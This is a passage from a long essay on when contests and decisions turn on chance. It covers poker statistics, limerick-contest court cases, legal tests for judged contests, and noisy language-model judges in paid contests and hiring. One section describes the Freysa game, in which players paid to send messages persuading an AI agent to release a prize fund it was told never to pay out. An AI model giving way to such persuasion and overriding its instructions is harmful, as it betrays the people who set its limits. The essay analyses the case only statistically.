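| 10,000 | 96% | 92% |

In a comparison of the extremes, the better group reached 75% after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours at one table. With the best and worst tenths, it took 6,512 hands. But the two groups mostly played against other people, and skill would probably show sooner if they played each other.

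Applied to the court's finding on fantasy sports, the same formula gives a skill share of only 22% for FanDuel's most active players, who won 61% of the time. That share is for a single contest against their usual opponents. The most active players are not necessarily the best, so a strong player facing a weak one could win much more often.

In *Skat and Poker* (2020), economists at Heidelberg University compared poker with chess and the German card game skat. They calculated players' ratings from over four million online games, reasoning that the more skill matters, the further apart the ratings will be. The standard deviation was over 170 points for chess and no more than 30 for poker and skat. When the economists replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, the standard deviation for chess fell to 45. Poker and skat were both below even that figure, so the economists concluded that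 both games depend mainly on luck. German courts nevertheless treat skat as a game of skill and poker as a game of chance.

On the usual chess rating scale, a lead of 30 points gives a player about a 54% chance of winning one game. The economists found that a poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent has roughly a 75% chance of having won more games after about 100. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1,471 hands because the studies compared different players and measured success differently, but both found that skill outweighs luck only over a long session.

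Mike Orkin uses a much more lenient measure in the statistics magazine *Chance*, calling a game skill-based if even one player does significantly better than luck allows. Orkin analysed bets on pairs of events within sports matches, where guessing wins 25% of the time. Of 1,460 players with at least 20 bets, 50 passed a strict statistical test. The most convincing record was 197 wins in 473 bets, or 42%. Orkin concludes that the game has no material degree of chance, but the other 1,410 players' results were within the range of luck, and even the player with the most convincing record lost most of the bets. The method can detect skill but does not measure how much skill affects the results. Orkin also notes that the statisticians in such cases usually work for the game companies' lawyers.

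### One round or the long run

Poker is mostly luck over a single hand and mostly skill over several thousand. The dominant-factor test does not specify how many hands to consider, and courts have chosen differently.

In North Carolina, four witnesses told an appeals court that poker was a game of skill. A law-enforcement officer described a televised hand in which a player with a 91% chance of winning had lost. The court noted that the witnesses seemed to agree that chance may dominate a single hand but that the best players would probably win over a long game. It held that poker was a game of chance, reasoning in part that no skill can turn a two into an ace. Like Karmeier, the court asked whether skill can override chance, and under that approach playing more hands may not make poker a game of skill.

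The best-known decision the other way concerned Lawrence DiCristina, who ran poker games in New York. In 2012, the federal judge Jack Weinstein threw out DiCristina's conviction after hearing statistical evidence from both sides. JURIST's *Poker* (2012) explains that he relied on the role of skill in the long run to conclude that skill dominates even a single hand. An appeals court later reinstated the conviction because the business was illegal under federal law even if poker involves more skill than luck, according to the ABA Journal's *Is poker more a game of skill?*. The court therefore did not decide whether skill dominates a single hand.

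DiCristina's expert witness, the economist Randal Heeb, compared poker to baseball, where every pitch requires skill but it takes many pitches to show which team is better. Heeb had studied 415 million hands and estimated that about 880 were enough to distinguish strong players from weak ones with 90% confidence. Potter van Loon and colleagues think his method underestimates the number of hands needed, because it judged players' style and their winnings on the same hands. A run of good cards can make someone both play more aggressively and win more.

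Heeb's comparison supports the claim that skill is present in every hand, but Weinstein needed the stronger claim that skill outweighs chance in every hand. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads will be ahead after 10,000 tosses about 98% of the time. The bias is therefore easy to demonstrate, even though each toss is still almost entirely luck. More data makes people surer that a small advantage exists, but it doesn't make the advantage any larger in a single round.

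*Better Good Than Lucky* offers a better argument about single hands, which is that the cards often do not decide them. In one study of online poker, the player whose cards would have won at the end took the money only 31% of the time at a typical table of nine, because players with better cards often folded. Someone who wins by bluffing has not won by being dealt better cards. The government's expert, David DeRosa, replied that a bluffer cannot control whether the others fold. The bluffer's success may owe a lot to skill, but the loss of the best cards does not prove it.

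DeRosa also argued that the single hand is the right unit because a player can win one lucky hand and leave with the money. This argument is reasonable for a cash game but fails for a tournament, where people pay once, receive chips with no cash value and win a prize only by lasting through many hands. Heeb estimated that 880 hands take about 30 hours of live play, roughly the length of a three-day tournament at the World Series of Poker.

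A court could therefore judge a game by what one payment buys. Suppose the better player wins each round 55% of the time. If people pay for each round separately, skill's share by the formula above is 10%, and it is a game of chance. If they pay once for a match of 101 rounds, the better player wins 84% of matches and skill's share is 68%, so it becomes a game of skill. Someone who pays to enter a single short contest gets only one round, so it doesn't help them that the best entrant would probably come out ahead after a hundred.

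## When a judged contest becomes a lottery

An essay contest has no equivalent of the cards that bring luck into poker, so if chance decides the result, it probably enters through the choice of winner. Courts had to consider that possibility more than a century ago because of a craze for limerick contests.

### The limerick craze

In 1907, British newspapers and magazines printed the first four lines of a limerick and offered cash for the best last line. Entry usually cost sixpence, paid by postal order. The Post Office handled nearly eleven million sixpenny orders in the second half of that year, mainly for limerick contests, according to the Auckland Star's *The Limerick's Popularity* (1908). Missing-word contests had already broken the gambling laws. According to Country Life, defenders of the limerick contests argued that finishing a limerick took at least some mental ability.

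The judging was harder to defend. One newspaper boasted of 169,000 entries. J. Scott Duckers, a solicitor who wrote a pamphlet for the National Anti-Gambling League, asked how a famous cricketer or novelist could judge even 40,000. According to the Dominion's *Limericks and Lotteries* (1908), Duckers said that boy and girl clerks picked out lines that struck them as original or smart, or that contained a pun, and the celebrity saw only those. The League was campaigning against the contests, but the arithmetic supports its objection. At 30 seconds a line, judging 40,000 lines would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

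In August 1907, the Attorney-General, John Walton, told Parliament that some contest organisers seemed to be choosing winners haphazardly. If so, he said, the contest was a lottery and also a fraud on the entrants, who had paid to have their entries judged on merit (Hansard, 1907).

Gertrude Jenkins sued for breach of contract after losing a contest with 17,621 entrants in the magazine *Ally Sloper's Half-Holiday*. The magazine's reply to her complaint had suggested that nobody read all the submitted lines, and she argued that it owed every entry equal consideration. The Court of Appeal found no evidence worth putting to a jury, according to Poetry Magazines' *Sue Your Mother*.

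*Blyth v. Hulton*, a separate case, had the opposite outcome. On 19 June 1908, the Court of Appeal decided that limerick contests in some Manchester papers were a lottery, according to a cable report in the New Zealand Herald (*Limericks a Lottery*, 1908). The following week, a member of Parliament asking a question in the Commons said the judge had called such a contest a lottery designed to look like a trial of skill (Hansard, 1908). An Australian chief justice later explained more precisely that, on the facts of the case, nobody comparing the entries on merit could possibly have chosen those winners. The result was therefore chance, even though all the entrants had written something and somebody had picked the winners.

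The ruling came too late to matter much, because sales of sixpenny postal orders had already fallen to under half a million in six months. A parliamentary committee proposed that newspapers should not charge entry fees for prize contests. The Spectator's *Lotteries and Advertisements* (1908) supported the idea, partly because organisers could invent new contests faster than cases could reach the Court of Appeal.

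### One judge and 3,700 lines

The High Court of Australia's *Sobye v. Levy* (1909) concerned a contest in which someone had read every entry. Levy, a Sydney tobacconist, charged a shilling for two Dudley cigars and a limerick ticket. Under the ticket's terms, £500 would go to the winners and the decision of a committee appointed by the proprietor would be final, but the terms included no criteria for choosing a winning line.

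The judge was P. J. Butler, an arts graduate who had done some journalism. He testified that he received about 3,700 lines, spent about a fortnight on them and picked the best 85 for prizes. He judged each line on its appropriateness, metre and rhyme. First prize went to "Dudley, the peer of cigars". Butler's pace was about 264 lines a day, which is tedious but possible. At that pace, one judge would have needed 21 months for the newspaper with 169,000 entries.

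A magistrate convicted Levy, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales overturned the conviction by a majority. The High Court then refused, by three to one, to hear a further appeal, so it never decided whether the contest was a lottery. *"Limericks" and Lotteries*, a press report in Papers Past, took the state court to mean that a contest is a lottery only if the prizes depend entirely on chance. Chief Justice Griffith did not accept that broad a principle. In his view, a contest could be a lottery even if it involved some skill, depending on the facts, including whether the organiser had been honest.

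In the same hearing, Griffith remarked that Levy had taken skilled advice and acted on it, and that it would not affect the question if the judge he chose was incompetent. This is reasonable up to a point, because a judge with a poor ear for metre still responds to what is in the lines, and an entrant can win by writing lines that suit that judge. But if Butler's choices had borne no relation to appropriateness, metre or rhyme, his fortnight of honest reading would have produced much the same result as a random draw.

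Justice Isaacs, who dissented, thought that Butler's conduct could not settle the matter. Nothing on the ticket made excellence the standard, so the committee could have given the prize to the most absurd line without breaking any promise. The prosecution's lawyer had similarly argued that drawing the lines out of a hat would have met the conditions. For Isaacs, the question was what the customer had bargained for. The customer had bought a right to whatever the committee decided, and Butler's concern for metre was not part of the bargain.

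Griffith's approach depends on what the judge did, and Isaacs's on what the organiser promised. Each leaves a gap. An organiser with vague rules can satisfy Griffith by finding a conscientious judge, although the entrants had no way of knowing what to aim for. An organiser with excellent rules might satisfy Isaacs and then ignore them. (Walton would have called that fraud.)

The outcome of a 1915 South African case was closer to Griffith. A contest advertised in the Transvaal charged a shilling to enter and offered prizes for the best title to a picture. A sole judge chose the winners in good faith, based on the originality or wit of the titles, and the court held that the contest depended on skill, according to LawLibrary, an online collection of South African law.

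### Honest judges with no best answer

In California, even good faith was not enough to keep a judged contest from being a lottery. In 1936, Robert Rehm appealed his conviction for possessing tickets to the "Grand National Treasure Hunt". A ticket cost a dollar, and first prize was $25,000. Entrants received six cartoons, each with 24 or 25 suggested titles, and had to pick the most appropriate title for each one. A committee of competent judges would rank the answers, and a short essay would settle any tie.

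Judge Bishop (1936), in *People v. Rehm*, accepted that the committee would deliberate and reach a decision. The contest was still a lottery, because no standard made one title better than all the others. Every cartoon was a jumble of unrelated objects, and several titles fitted some object in it equally well. Bishop compared this to choosing between the names of American states, such as Arizona, Utah and Vermont. The judges could have debated such a list for a week, and a contestant would still have needed luck to agree with them.

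Bishop then put a number on it. Suppose an entrant rules out the poor titles and keeps the nine best for each cartoon. The chance of matching the judges on all six is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{531{,}441}$$

or less than one in half a million. An entrant who picked at random from 24 titles each time would have a chance of one in 191 million. Careful thought therefore makes a perfect match 360 times as likely, and still leaves it almost entirely to luck.

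The calculation assumes that the nine titles are equally good and that the judges' choice among them is unpredictable. It also considers only a perfect match, though an entrant could win without one. Among 10,000 careful entrants, about 19 would match the judges on four or more cartoons, and one of them would probably win the prize. But these 19 would have the same skill as the other 9,981, so Bishop's conclusion still holds.

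The assumption that the titles are equally good is easier to dispute, and Judge Schauer, one of Bishop's colleagues, disputed it. He found some titles more appropriate than others and would not rule out that one could rationally be the best. He upheld the conviction on the narrower ground that Rehm had understood the scheme to be a lottery. If Schauer was right about the titles, an entrant with good taste had an advantage. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the judges on each cartoon would match all six once in 64 attempts on average.

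*People v. Rehm* does not make every contest of taste a lottery. The cartoon entrants could only choose from a printed list, whereas essay writers can improve their entries. But Bishop's reasoning applies to a late stage of many contests. If a judge gives nine essays the same top mark and the stated standard cannot separate them, the winner must be chosen by something else.

### Four conditions

No court in these cases gave a complete test for judged contests, but their reasons suggest four conditions:

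1. A standard exists by which some entries are better than others.
2. Entrants know the standard when they pay.
3. The judge is able to apply it to every entry.
4. The judge does apply it.

The cartoon contest had no standard, and Isaacs thought that Levy's customers didn't know theirs. The publisher in *Blyth* could not have applied a standard, and the organisers Walton complained about didn't bother to apply one. The list is stricter than Griffith's view, because a contest can fail it even if nobody is dishonest.

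American decisions give further support, especially for telling entrants how they will be judged. The South Carolina Attorney General (2010) collected several in an opinion on a contest to win a house. Entrants paid $100 and wrote about how a new home would change their lives, and three anonymous judges would choose the winner based on writing skill and who would benefit most. The Attorney General concluded that this was an illegal lottery because the contest's website gave neither clear criteria nor the judges' qualifications.

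By contrast, Alabama's Supreme Court had approved a 1948 contest for statements about Pepsi-Cola. Both the entrants and the judges knew the criteria, which were aptness, originality and interest. Those are hardly more precise than "writing skills", so courts do not seem to require a measurable standard. An announced standard that entrants can aim at may be enough, if the judges honestly use it.

The case most relevant to automated judging is *Lucky Calendar v. Cohen*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1956. Shoppers wrote advertising jingles, employees of an outside firm screened them, and a Dr. Allen chose the winners from the remaining entries. The screeners considered neatness, but Allen did not, so they might have thrown out the jingle he would have liked best. Many entrants' chances of reaching Allen also depended on the quality of the other jingles from the same store. The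 court held that chance was the main factor in selecting the winners, and added that even partial dependence on chance was enough to taint the scheme.

It also relied on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that what a person "does not know and cannot find out is chance" for that person. On this view, a process can be chance for the entrant even if nothing in it is random. The imaginary contest that passes essays based on whether their code is odd or even is chance in this sense, because each essay's code is fixed but no entrant can predict it.

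### Testing a model judge on the conditions

Suppose a company charges $10 to enter a story contest with a $10,000 prize, receives 3,700 stories and has a language model score them.

Whether a standard exists depends on the company, because a model will return a number for almost any instruction, even a meaningless one. If told to score each story for "resonance", the model may write a fluent paragraph about the resonance of every entry, but the resulting ranking is not evidence that one story has more of it than another. A human panel given the same instruction would probably ask what it meant.

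The company can tell entrants more about a model judge than anyone could tell them about Butler, because it can publish the criteria, the full instruction and the exact version of the model. If it publishes only "our AI's decision is final", it repeats the mistake on Levy's ticket. A carefully written private instruction would not answer Isaacs, because the company could replace it the next day without breaking any promise.

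Publishing everything also lets entrants test drafts and learn what the model scores highly. If it gives longer stories higher scores, entrants can discover this and adapt, so the bias is less like chance in Holmes's sense. The contest then partly rewards writing to suit the model, as CV screening can.

The model clearly does better than the limerick editors at reading every entry, since it can process 3,700 stories in hours without clerks to sift them. Even so, a company may reintroduce the sifting to save money, by having a cheap model cut 3,700 stories to 100 before a better one picks the winner. If the two models have different instructions or tend to favor different kinds of stories, the contest has the same problem as the one in Lucky Calendar.

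Splitting the entries into groups can cause similar trouble. If the company divides the stories at random into three groups and sends the best of each to a final, the two best stories have about a one-in-three chance of landing in the same group. The second best then misses the final, while a weaker story reaches it. This matters if the runner-up also wins money, but not if there is only one prize and the judge is accurate.

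A model may still fail to apply the standard to the stories it has read. Its score can change between identical calls, and with 3,700 entries the top scores are likely to be close enough for this to change the winner. It can also give the same high score to hundreds of stories, as one of the updated models did with research proposals. If the software breaks ties by submission time, the earliest of those stories wins.

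Griffith's point about incompetence does not obviously apply to a noisy model. An incompetent human judge reads the lines once and forms one opinion, however poor. A noisy model can pick a different winner on each run, and nothing in the stories explains which run the company used. Choosing a winner this way is closer to drawing from a hat than to judging with bad taste. A model with a steady preference for ornate prose is more like Griffith's incompetent judge.

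Repeated runs also make fraud possible. A company could run the judge 20 times, keep the result it liked best and truthfully announce that the AI had picked the winner. To rule this out, the company would have to say in advance which run will count, or how it will combine several, and keep a record of every run.

### Chance before the judging starts

No court or gambling regulator appears to have ruled on a paid contest judged by a language model or issued guidance on one. The most detailed legal discussion is *AI-Judged Skill Contests*, by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov. Tokmakov sells written reviews of such contests for $240 and so has a reason to stress how complicated the question is, but the analysis is useful.

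Tokmakov looks for chance in three places. The first is the design of the game, where, for example, players may receive random prompts of unequal difficulty or a coin toss may settle ties. The second is the judging, where the same entry may get different scores. The third is the generation of entries when players use a model to make them, as in a contest for AI-generated pictures. Two people who type the same prompt can get quite different images.

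According to Tokmakov, many organisers overlook the role of luck in generating the pictures. If luck made one picture better than another, the ranking will reflect that luck even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Yet these organisers set the judge's temperature to zero, fix the model version and conclude that they are running a contest of skill.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an invented case. Suppose that differences in prompting skill give the pictures' scores a variance of 1, luck in generation adds another 1, and noise in the judge adds 0.25. Skill then accounts for 1 out of 2.25, or 44% of the variance. A judge with no noise raises this only to 50%. If every player can also generate five pictures and submit the best, the variance due to generation falls to about 0.45, and skill's share rises to 69%. (This assumes that players can tell which of their pictures is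 best.)

Tokmakov suggests both letting players refine their pictures and fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, so that the same prompt always produces the same picture. Fixing the seed treats everyone who types the same words equally, but it does not give them control. If adding a comma changes the picture unpredictably, a player with only one attempt still depends on luck. A fixed seed helps much more if players can experiment before they submit.

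Tokmakov prefers evidence that experienced players reliably beat novices over many rounds. Such evidence would show that skill matters, but not that it decides a single paid round. Poker players faced the same difficulty in court. The advice to have people review results that fall within the judge's scoring noise is easier to apply to a single contest, as long as the rules also specify what standard the reviewers should use.

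A payment company may be the first outsider to ask such questions. Tokmakov warns that firms such as Stripe and PayPal flag paid contests with prizes, and may want to see the rules, the method of choosing winners and sometimes a lawyer's opinion. An organiser may therefore have to argue that the contest rewards skill long before a court is involved.

### One success in 482 messages

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa put it in charge of a prize fund and instructed it never to pay out. People paid to send it messages, and anyone who persuaded it to release the fund would win the money. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one succeeded and won $47,316. The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each one, and the last cost $449.

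The contest had an entry fee and a prize, so the remaining question is whether chance decided who won. The result may look like proof of skill, since one person managed what 481 earlier messages had not. But suppose the messages made no difference, and each had a 1 in 482 chance of setting off a payment. The probability of at least one success would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{482}\right)^{482} \approx 63\%$$

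So a single win is about what a pure lottery with those odds would produce. The game was also set to end at the first win, so there could be only one winner to compare with the losers. Even if every message had the same chance of winning, a first win on attempt 482 would be reasonably compatible with any chance from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 19,000.

None of this shows that the win was luck. The Block reports that a similar approach won the second game, which suggests that the content of the message mattered. By itself this is only weak evidence, because later players had seen the first message succeed, and if many copied it, the next lucky message would probably have looked similar.

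The games also tied the result to things other than persuasion. If time ran out with no winner, a larger share of the fund would generally go to whoever had sent the last message, which rewarded timing and willingness to pay. In the third game, the developers hid Freysa's instructions and revealed them over seven days, so early players knew less than later ones about what they had to overcome. A later contest promised the whole fund to the entry with the "maximum memetic resonance" but left the scoring method to be revealed afterwards, so entrants were not told the standard when they entered, and it is doubtful that there was one.

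### A replay test

The developers could find out how much the winning message mattered by sending it another 100 times and counting the payments. Each time, they would restore the same model version, instructions, settings and preceding conversation. They would have to leave the original success out of the count, because they picked that message for having succeeded. They would then do the same with the other 481 messages.

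Three invented patterns show what they might find. Any of them could have produced the one success in 482.

| Suppose that | Chance of at least one success in the game | Average successes when the winning message runs 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 1 in 482 chance | 63% | 0.2 |
| 20 messages have a 5% chance each and the rest have none | 64% | 5 |
| One message has a 90% chance and the rest have none | 90% | 90 |

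If the game were a pure lottery, the winning message would have only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding three or more times in 100 replays. A message with a true success rate of 5% would have an 88% chance of doing so. A hundred replays would therefore usually be enough to tell these cases apart.

A court would have the most trouble with the middle row. Skill separates 20 good messages from 462 that have no chance, but luck and the order of play decide which of the 20 wins. Under the dominant-factor test, the organiser could point to the 462, and the other side could point out that the winning message would have failed 19 times out of 20. Under the material-element test, the organiser would probably lose.

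A replay can't show whether a player is skilled, because somebody might stumble on a message that works 90% of the time. To test the players' skill, the developers could change Freysa's instructions, ask the original players for new messages, and check whether those whose first messages did well in the replays do well again. They could also reword the winning message without changing its idea. If it stops working when "however" becomes "but", the player probably got lucky with the wording.

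The same test works for an ordinary judged contest. The organiser of the story contest would rerun the whole judging 100 times, including any screening round, and count how often each story wins. Shuffling the order of the stories and using several equivalent wordings of the instruction would show chance effects that identical reruns miss. If the announced winner comes first in 90 of the 100 runs, chance had little to do with the model's choice. If it comes first in only 8, and a dozen other stories win about as often, the organiser has in effect picked the winner by lottery from a group of finalists. The organiser would need to run the test promptly and keep the records, since the provider may withdraw the model.

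A high score on the replay test would not satisfy Isaacs if the rules contained no promises, and it would not show whether the model always picks the longest story. To detect that bias, the organiser would also have to add test entries that vary length and quality separately.

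## Whether arbitrary variation is unfair

Gambling law mainly concerns contests that people pay to enter. The job applicant who scored 62 on one call and 58 on the next paid nothing, so it makes no difference to them whether the company ran a lottery in the legal sense. They can still complain that the decision was unfair, even if the judge has no bias against any group.

### The argument from like cases

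The complaint has three steps:

1. A fair decision-maker treats like cases alike.
2. A noisy judge treats identical cases differently.
3. A noisy judge is therefore unfair, even if it puts no group at a disadvantage.

Decisions can be unstable for individuals while groups fare almost equally. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite consumer complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles suggesting writers of different ages, places, education and social class. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact. Each model then decided whether the complainant in each of its own versions should receive money. On 1,000 complaints, no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% from GPT-5-mini.

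Those rates look small partly because the models awarded money in only 8.6% and 11.4% of cases. They imply that about 22% of GPT-4o-mini's awards and 28% of GPT-5-mini's would have been denied if the complaint had been written in another of the styles. Some rewrites changed a fact, but GPT-4o-mini's decisions were almost as unstable among the rewrites that passed a check. Priest also put every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles by 94% but didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable.

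Step 2 depends on what "treats" means. If two applicants send in the same CV and the judge passes it on 60% of calls, then 48% of the time one applicant will get through and the other won't. The company could say that it still treated them alike, because both had the same chance of passing.

Step 1 is also open to doubt, at least for private employers and lenders. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that cases are alike only relative to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. If the factory hires only one of them, the other's complaint is in effect that the factory is bad at finding widget makers. That may be true, but an employer has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently.

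Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. An employer who rejects people because of their race wrongs them, whether or not the decision is arbitrary. An employer who advertises certain criteria may also owe it to applicants to use them, since people spend time applying on that understanding, though Creel and Hellman are unsure how far this duty goes. This duty is easier to defend in a paid contest, where the organiser has taken money in return for a judgment on merit. The first step therefore holds where the decision-maker owes people a judgment on merit, but it doesn't hold for every private choice.

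### Lotteries among equals

Even where the duty exists, people often consider a lottery fair. The philosopher John Broome explains why in *Fairness* (1990). A person has a claim to something if others owe it to them for reasons of fairness, perhaps because of need or merit. Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients with equal claims to one kidney can't share it, but a lottery can give each an equal chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

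Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. Destroying the kidney would therefore be fair, though obviously terrible. The lottery keeps some of that fairness and still saves a life.

So if two applicants are equally good and the company has one place, it seems wrong to call the outcome unfair just because call noise decided it. Broome goes further and recommends a weighted lottery when claims are unequal, so that stronger claims get better odds but weaker ones still get some chance. A noisy judge can closely resemble such a lottery. If one CV deserves 80 points and another 70, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the better CV wins 92% of the time.

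The resemblance is limited, because those odds come from the model's noise and nobody chose them to match the applicants' claims. A lottery weighted by the two scores would give the better CV a 53% chance, while a judge with a standard deviation of 20 points would give it 64%. The odds can also favour the weaker applicant. If the weaker CV has a polished style that earns it an extra 15 points on every call, the judge with a standard deviation of 5 gives the better CV only a 24% chance.

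It is also doubtful that a lottery should include people with unequal claims. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that Broome asserts this without much argument, and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that the fairness a lottery adds should never outweigh fairness in the outcome. On that view, a lottery could break a tie but could not justify passing over a better candidate.

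Finally, the company did not tell anyone it was holding a lottery. The applicant with 58 points may conclude that their CV is too weak and pay for a course they don't need, when they would have got through on another call. After a declared draw, they would know they had lost by chance, and they could ask how the draw worked. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one if people suspect that the natural one is biased. Call noise is a natural lottery, and an organiser who hasn't measured it can't say whether equal applicants had equal odds.

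The like-cases argument therefore proves less than it seems to. When call noise settles a choice between equals, the result need not be unfair, though it is misleading to present it as a finding of merit. Noise that regularly overrides real differences is harder to defend.

### Ten employers and one judge

Creel and Hellman think the more serious problem begins when many decision-makers use the same judge. If one employer interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces, everyone else can apply elsewhere, but not if every employer uses that rule. Being shut out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Even a rule that serves the employers' interests might not be justified.

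Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer offers interviews to about 70 of them.

| What the ten employers use | Interviews offered | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge that always passes the same 70 people | 700 | 30 |
| One noisy judge that passes 70 people on 96% of calls and the other 30 on 10% | About 700 | About 10 |
| Ten independent noisy judges that each pass anyone 70% of the time | About 700 | Practically none |

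Both setups produce nearly the same number of interviews but distribute them differently. With the fixed judge, 70 people get ten interviews each and 30 get none. With the ten independent judges, everyone gets at least one interview and most people get between five and nine, even though each of these judges does much worse than the fixed judge on a test of repeatability.

The middle row shows that making a judge deterministic can increase the harm. Suppose the judge returns a verdict without reasoning first, and all ten employers set its temperature to zero. Each applicant then gets the judge's most likely verdict from every employer, and the number with no interview rises from about 10 to 30. This assumes the employers all use the same instruction. If they write their own, some variation may remain, since a lower temperature can make the wording matter more.

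A model can also score candidates consistently but barely better than chance. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Laya, an open decision model that gave identical scores in all seven runs. On a separate set of labelled CVs, its scores would rank a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one only about 52% of the time. If ten employers adopted it, they would all reject the same people on grounds that had almost nothing to do with suitability.

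Real hiring data show some of this pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications to 156 employers that all used software from the vendor pymetrics. The software was not a language model and scored people on how they played online games. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. But in an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to large US firms, and the share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was close to what it would be if the firms had decided independently.

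When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each applicant got a positive recommendation from at least one, so being a weak candidate may not explain why some people are rejected everywhere they apply. They calculate that applicants would need to send 25 applications each for fewer than 0.1% to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

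Using different language models helps only partly, because their verdicts are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been poor fits for the job.

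Models that judge better can also agree more with each other. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The models chose between two invented job candidates at a time. After post-training, differences in qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in their choices, up from 9.3%. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

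Bone and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times and counted a model as rejecting a candidate if it chose them less than half the time. A candidate whom all ten models choose on 45% of calls therefore counts as excluded. If ten employers each made a single call, that candidate would have a 99.7% chance of being chosen at least once. If each employer instead took a majority vote over many calls, the candidate would probably be rejected by all ten. Majority voting is the usual remedy for random variation between calls, but it can turn a slight disadvantage into rejection by every employer.

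Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared judge doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If ten employers have one job each and 100 people apply, 90 people won't get a job whether or not the employers share a judge. Rejection by the first employer also doesn't mean rejection by the rest, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the winner takes a job. They also doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who never gets hired.

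This is a good reply to the claim that a shared judge must leave more people unemployed. It is weaker for loans or professional licences, where the number of successful applicants isn't fixed. Even in hiring, an interview can reveal strengths that a CV judge missed, and people the judge always rejects never get that chance. Hedden and Raghavan find the argument from information more convincing, because several different judges can together identify good candidates more accurately than one. They add that a single judge made by combining many could do as well, if it were practical to build.

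### Randomising on purpose

If noise can spread opportunities more widely, an organiser might add some deliberately. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) recommend this when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it. They draw on Broome's theory of fairness. They also argue that nobody knows exactly how strong each claim is, so always choosing the highest score treats an uncertain estimate as fact.

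Their simplest method is a weighted lottery. If applicant $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, the chance of winning a draw is

$$P_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Three applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. If there is more than one place, the organiser removes the winner and draws again.

A full lottery can give absurd results. Jain and colleagues, adapting an objection by Hooker (2005), describe one patient with a 99% chance of surviving after treatment and another with a 1% chance. They accept that it would be very unfair if the second patient won the only treatment. They respond with a partial lottery, which draws lots only among the unclear cases. With 80 applicants for 20 places, for example, the top 10 could get in outright, the next 20 could enter a draw for the other 10 places, and the remaining 50 would be rejected.

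This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues tried it on Swiss data about unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter of predictions was right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half the places, as in the example above, lowered that rate by only 0.8%. The small drop makes sense because the predictions barely distinguished between people near the cut-off.

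Another of their methods suits noisy judges well. They trained 11 versions of a prediction model on different parts of the data, gave places to people whom every version selected, and held a weighted lottery among those whom only some versions selected. An employer could do something similar by calling a language model repeatedly with different orders and wordings. Applicants shortlisted in every run would get a place. In the lottery for the remaining places, someone shortlisted in 6 of 11 runs would have twice the weight of someone shortlisted in 3.

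A company that runs a noisy judge once already runs something close to this lottery, because each applicant's chance equals the share of possible runs that would select them. But the company doesn't know the odds, and it tells rejected applicants that their scores were too low. Jain and colleagues raise a similar objection to relying on ordinary human inconsistency instead of deliberate randomness, which is that nothing ensures it distributes chances according to people's claims.

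Partial lotteries are already in use. The British Academy has drawn lots among small research grant applications that passed its quality threshold, and the Swiss National Science Foundation allows a draw between proposals that its reviewers can't separate. Jain and colleagues also mention lotteries for school places, medical schools and COVID-19 treatments. They don't recommend lotteries for everything. A draw would be unfair in a criminal court, which must judge each defendant separately. It also seems unfair in an exam with a fixed pass mark, because one student's pass doesn't take a place from anyone else.

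Openly using chance can create a legal problem in a paid contest. Suppose a story contest with a $10 entry fee has four finalists whom the judge can't separate. If the organiser announces that it will pick the winner at random, the contest may fail one of the American tests for a game of skill. If the organiser instead runs the judge once more and gives the prize to whichever story scores highest, the result may be just as random, but it looks like a judgment on merit. The law may make it riskier to admit to chance than to hide it. Free entry would usually avoid the problem, and so could splitting the prize four ways. Splitting also fits Broome's account, in which a lottery is a substitute for dividing a good that can't be divided.

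### Whether noise falls equally on different groups

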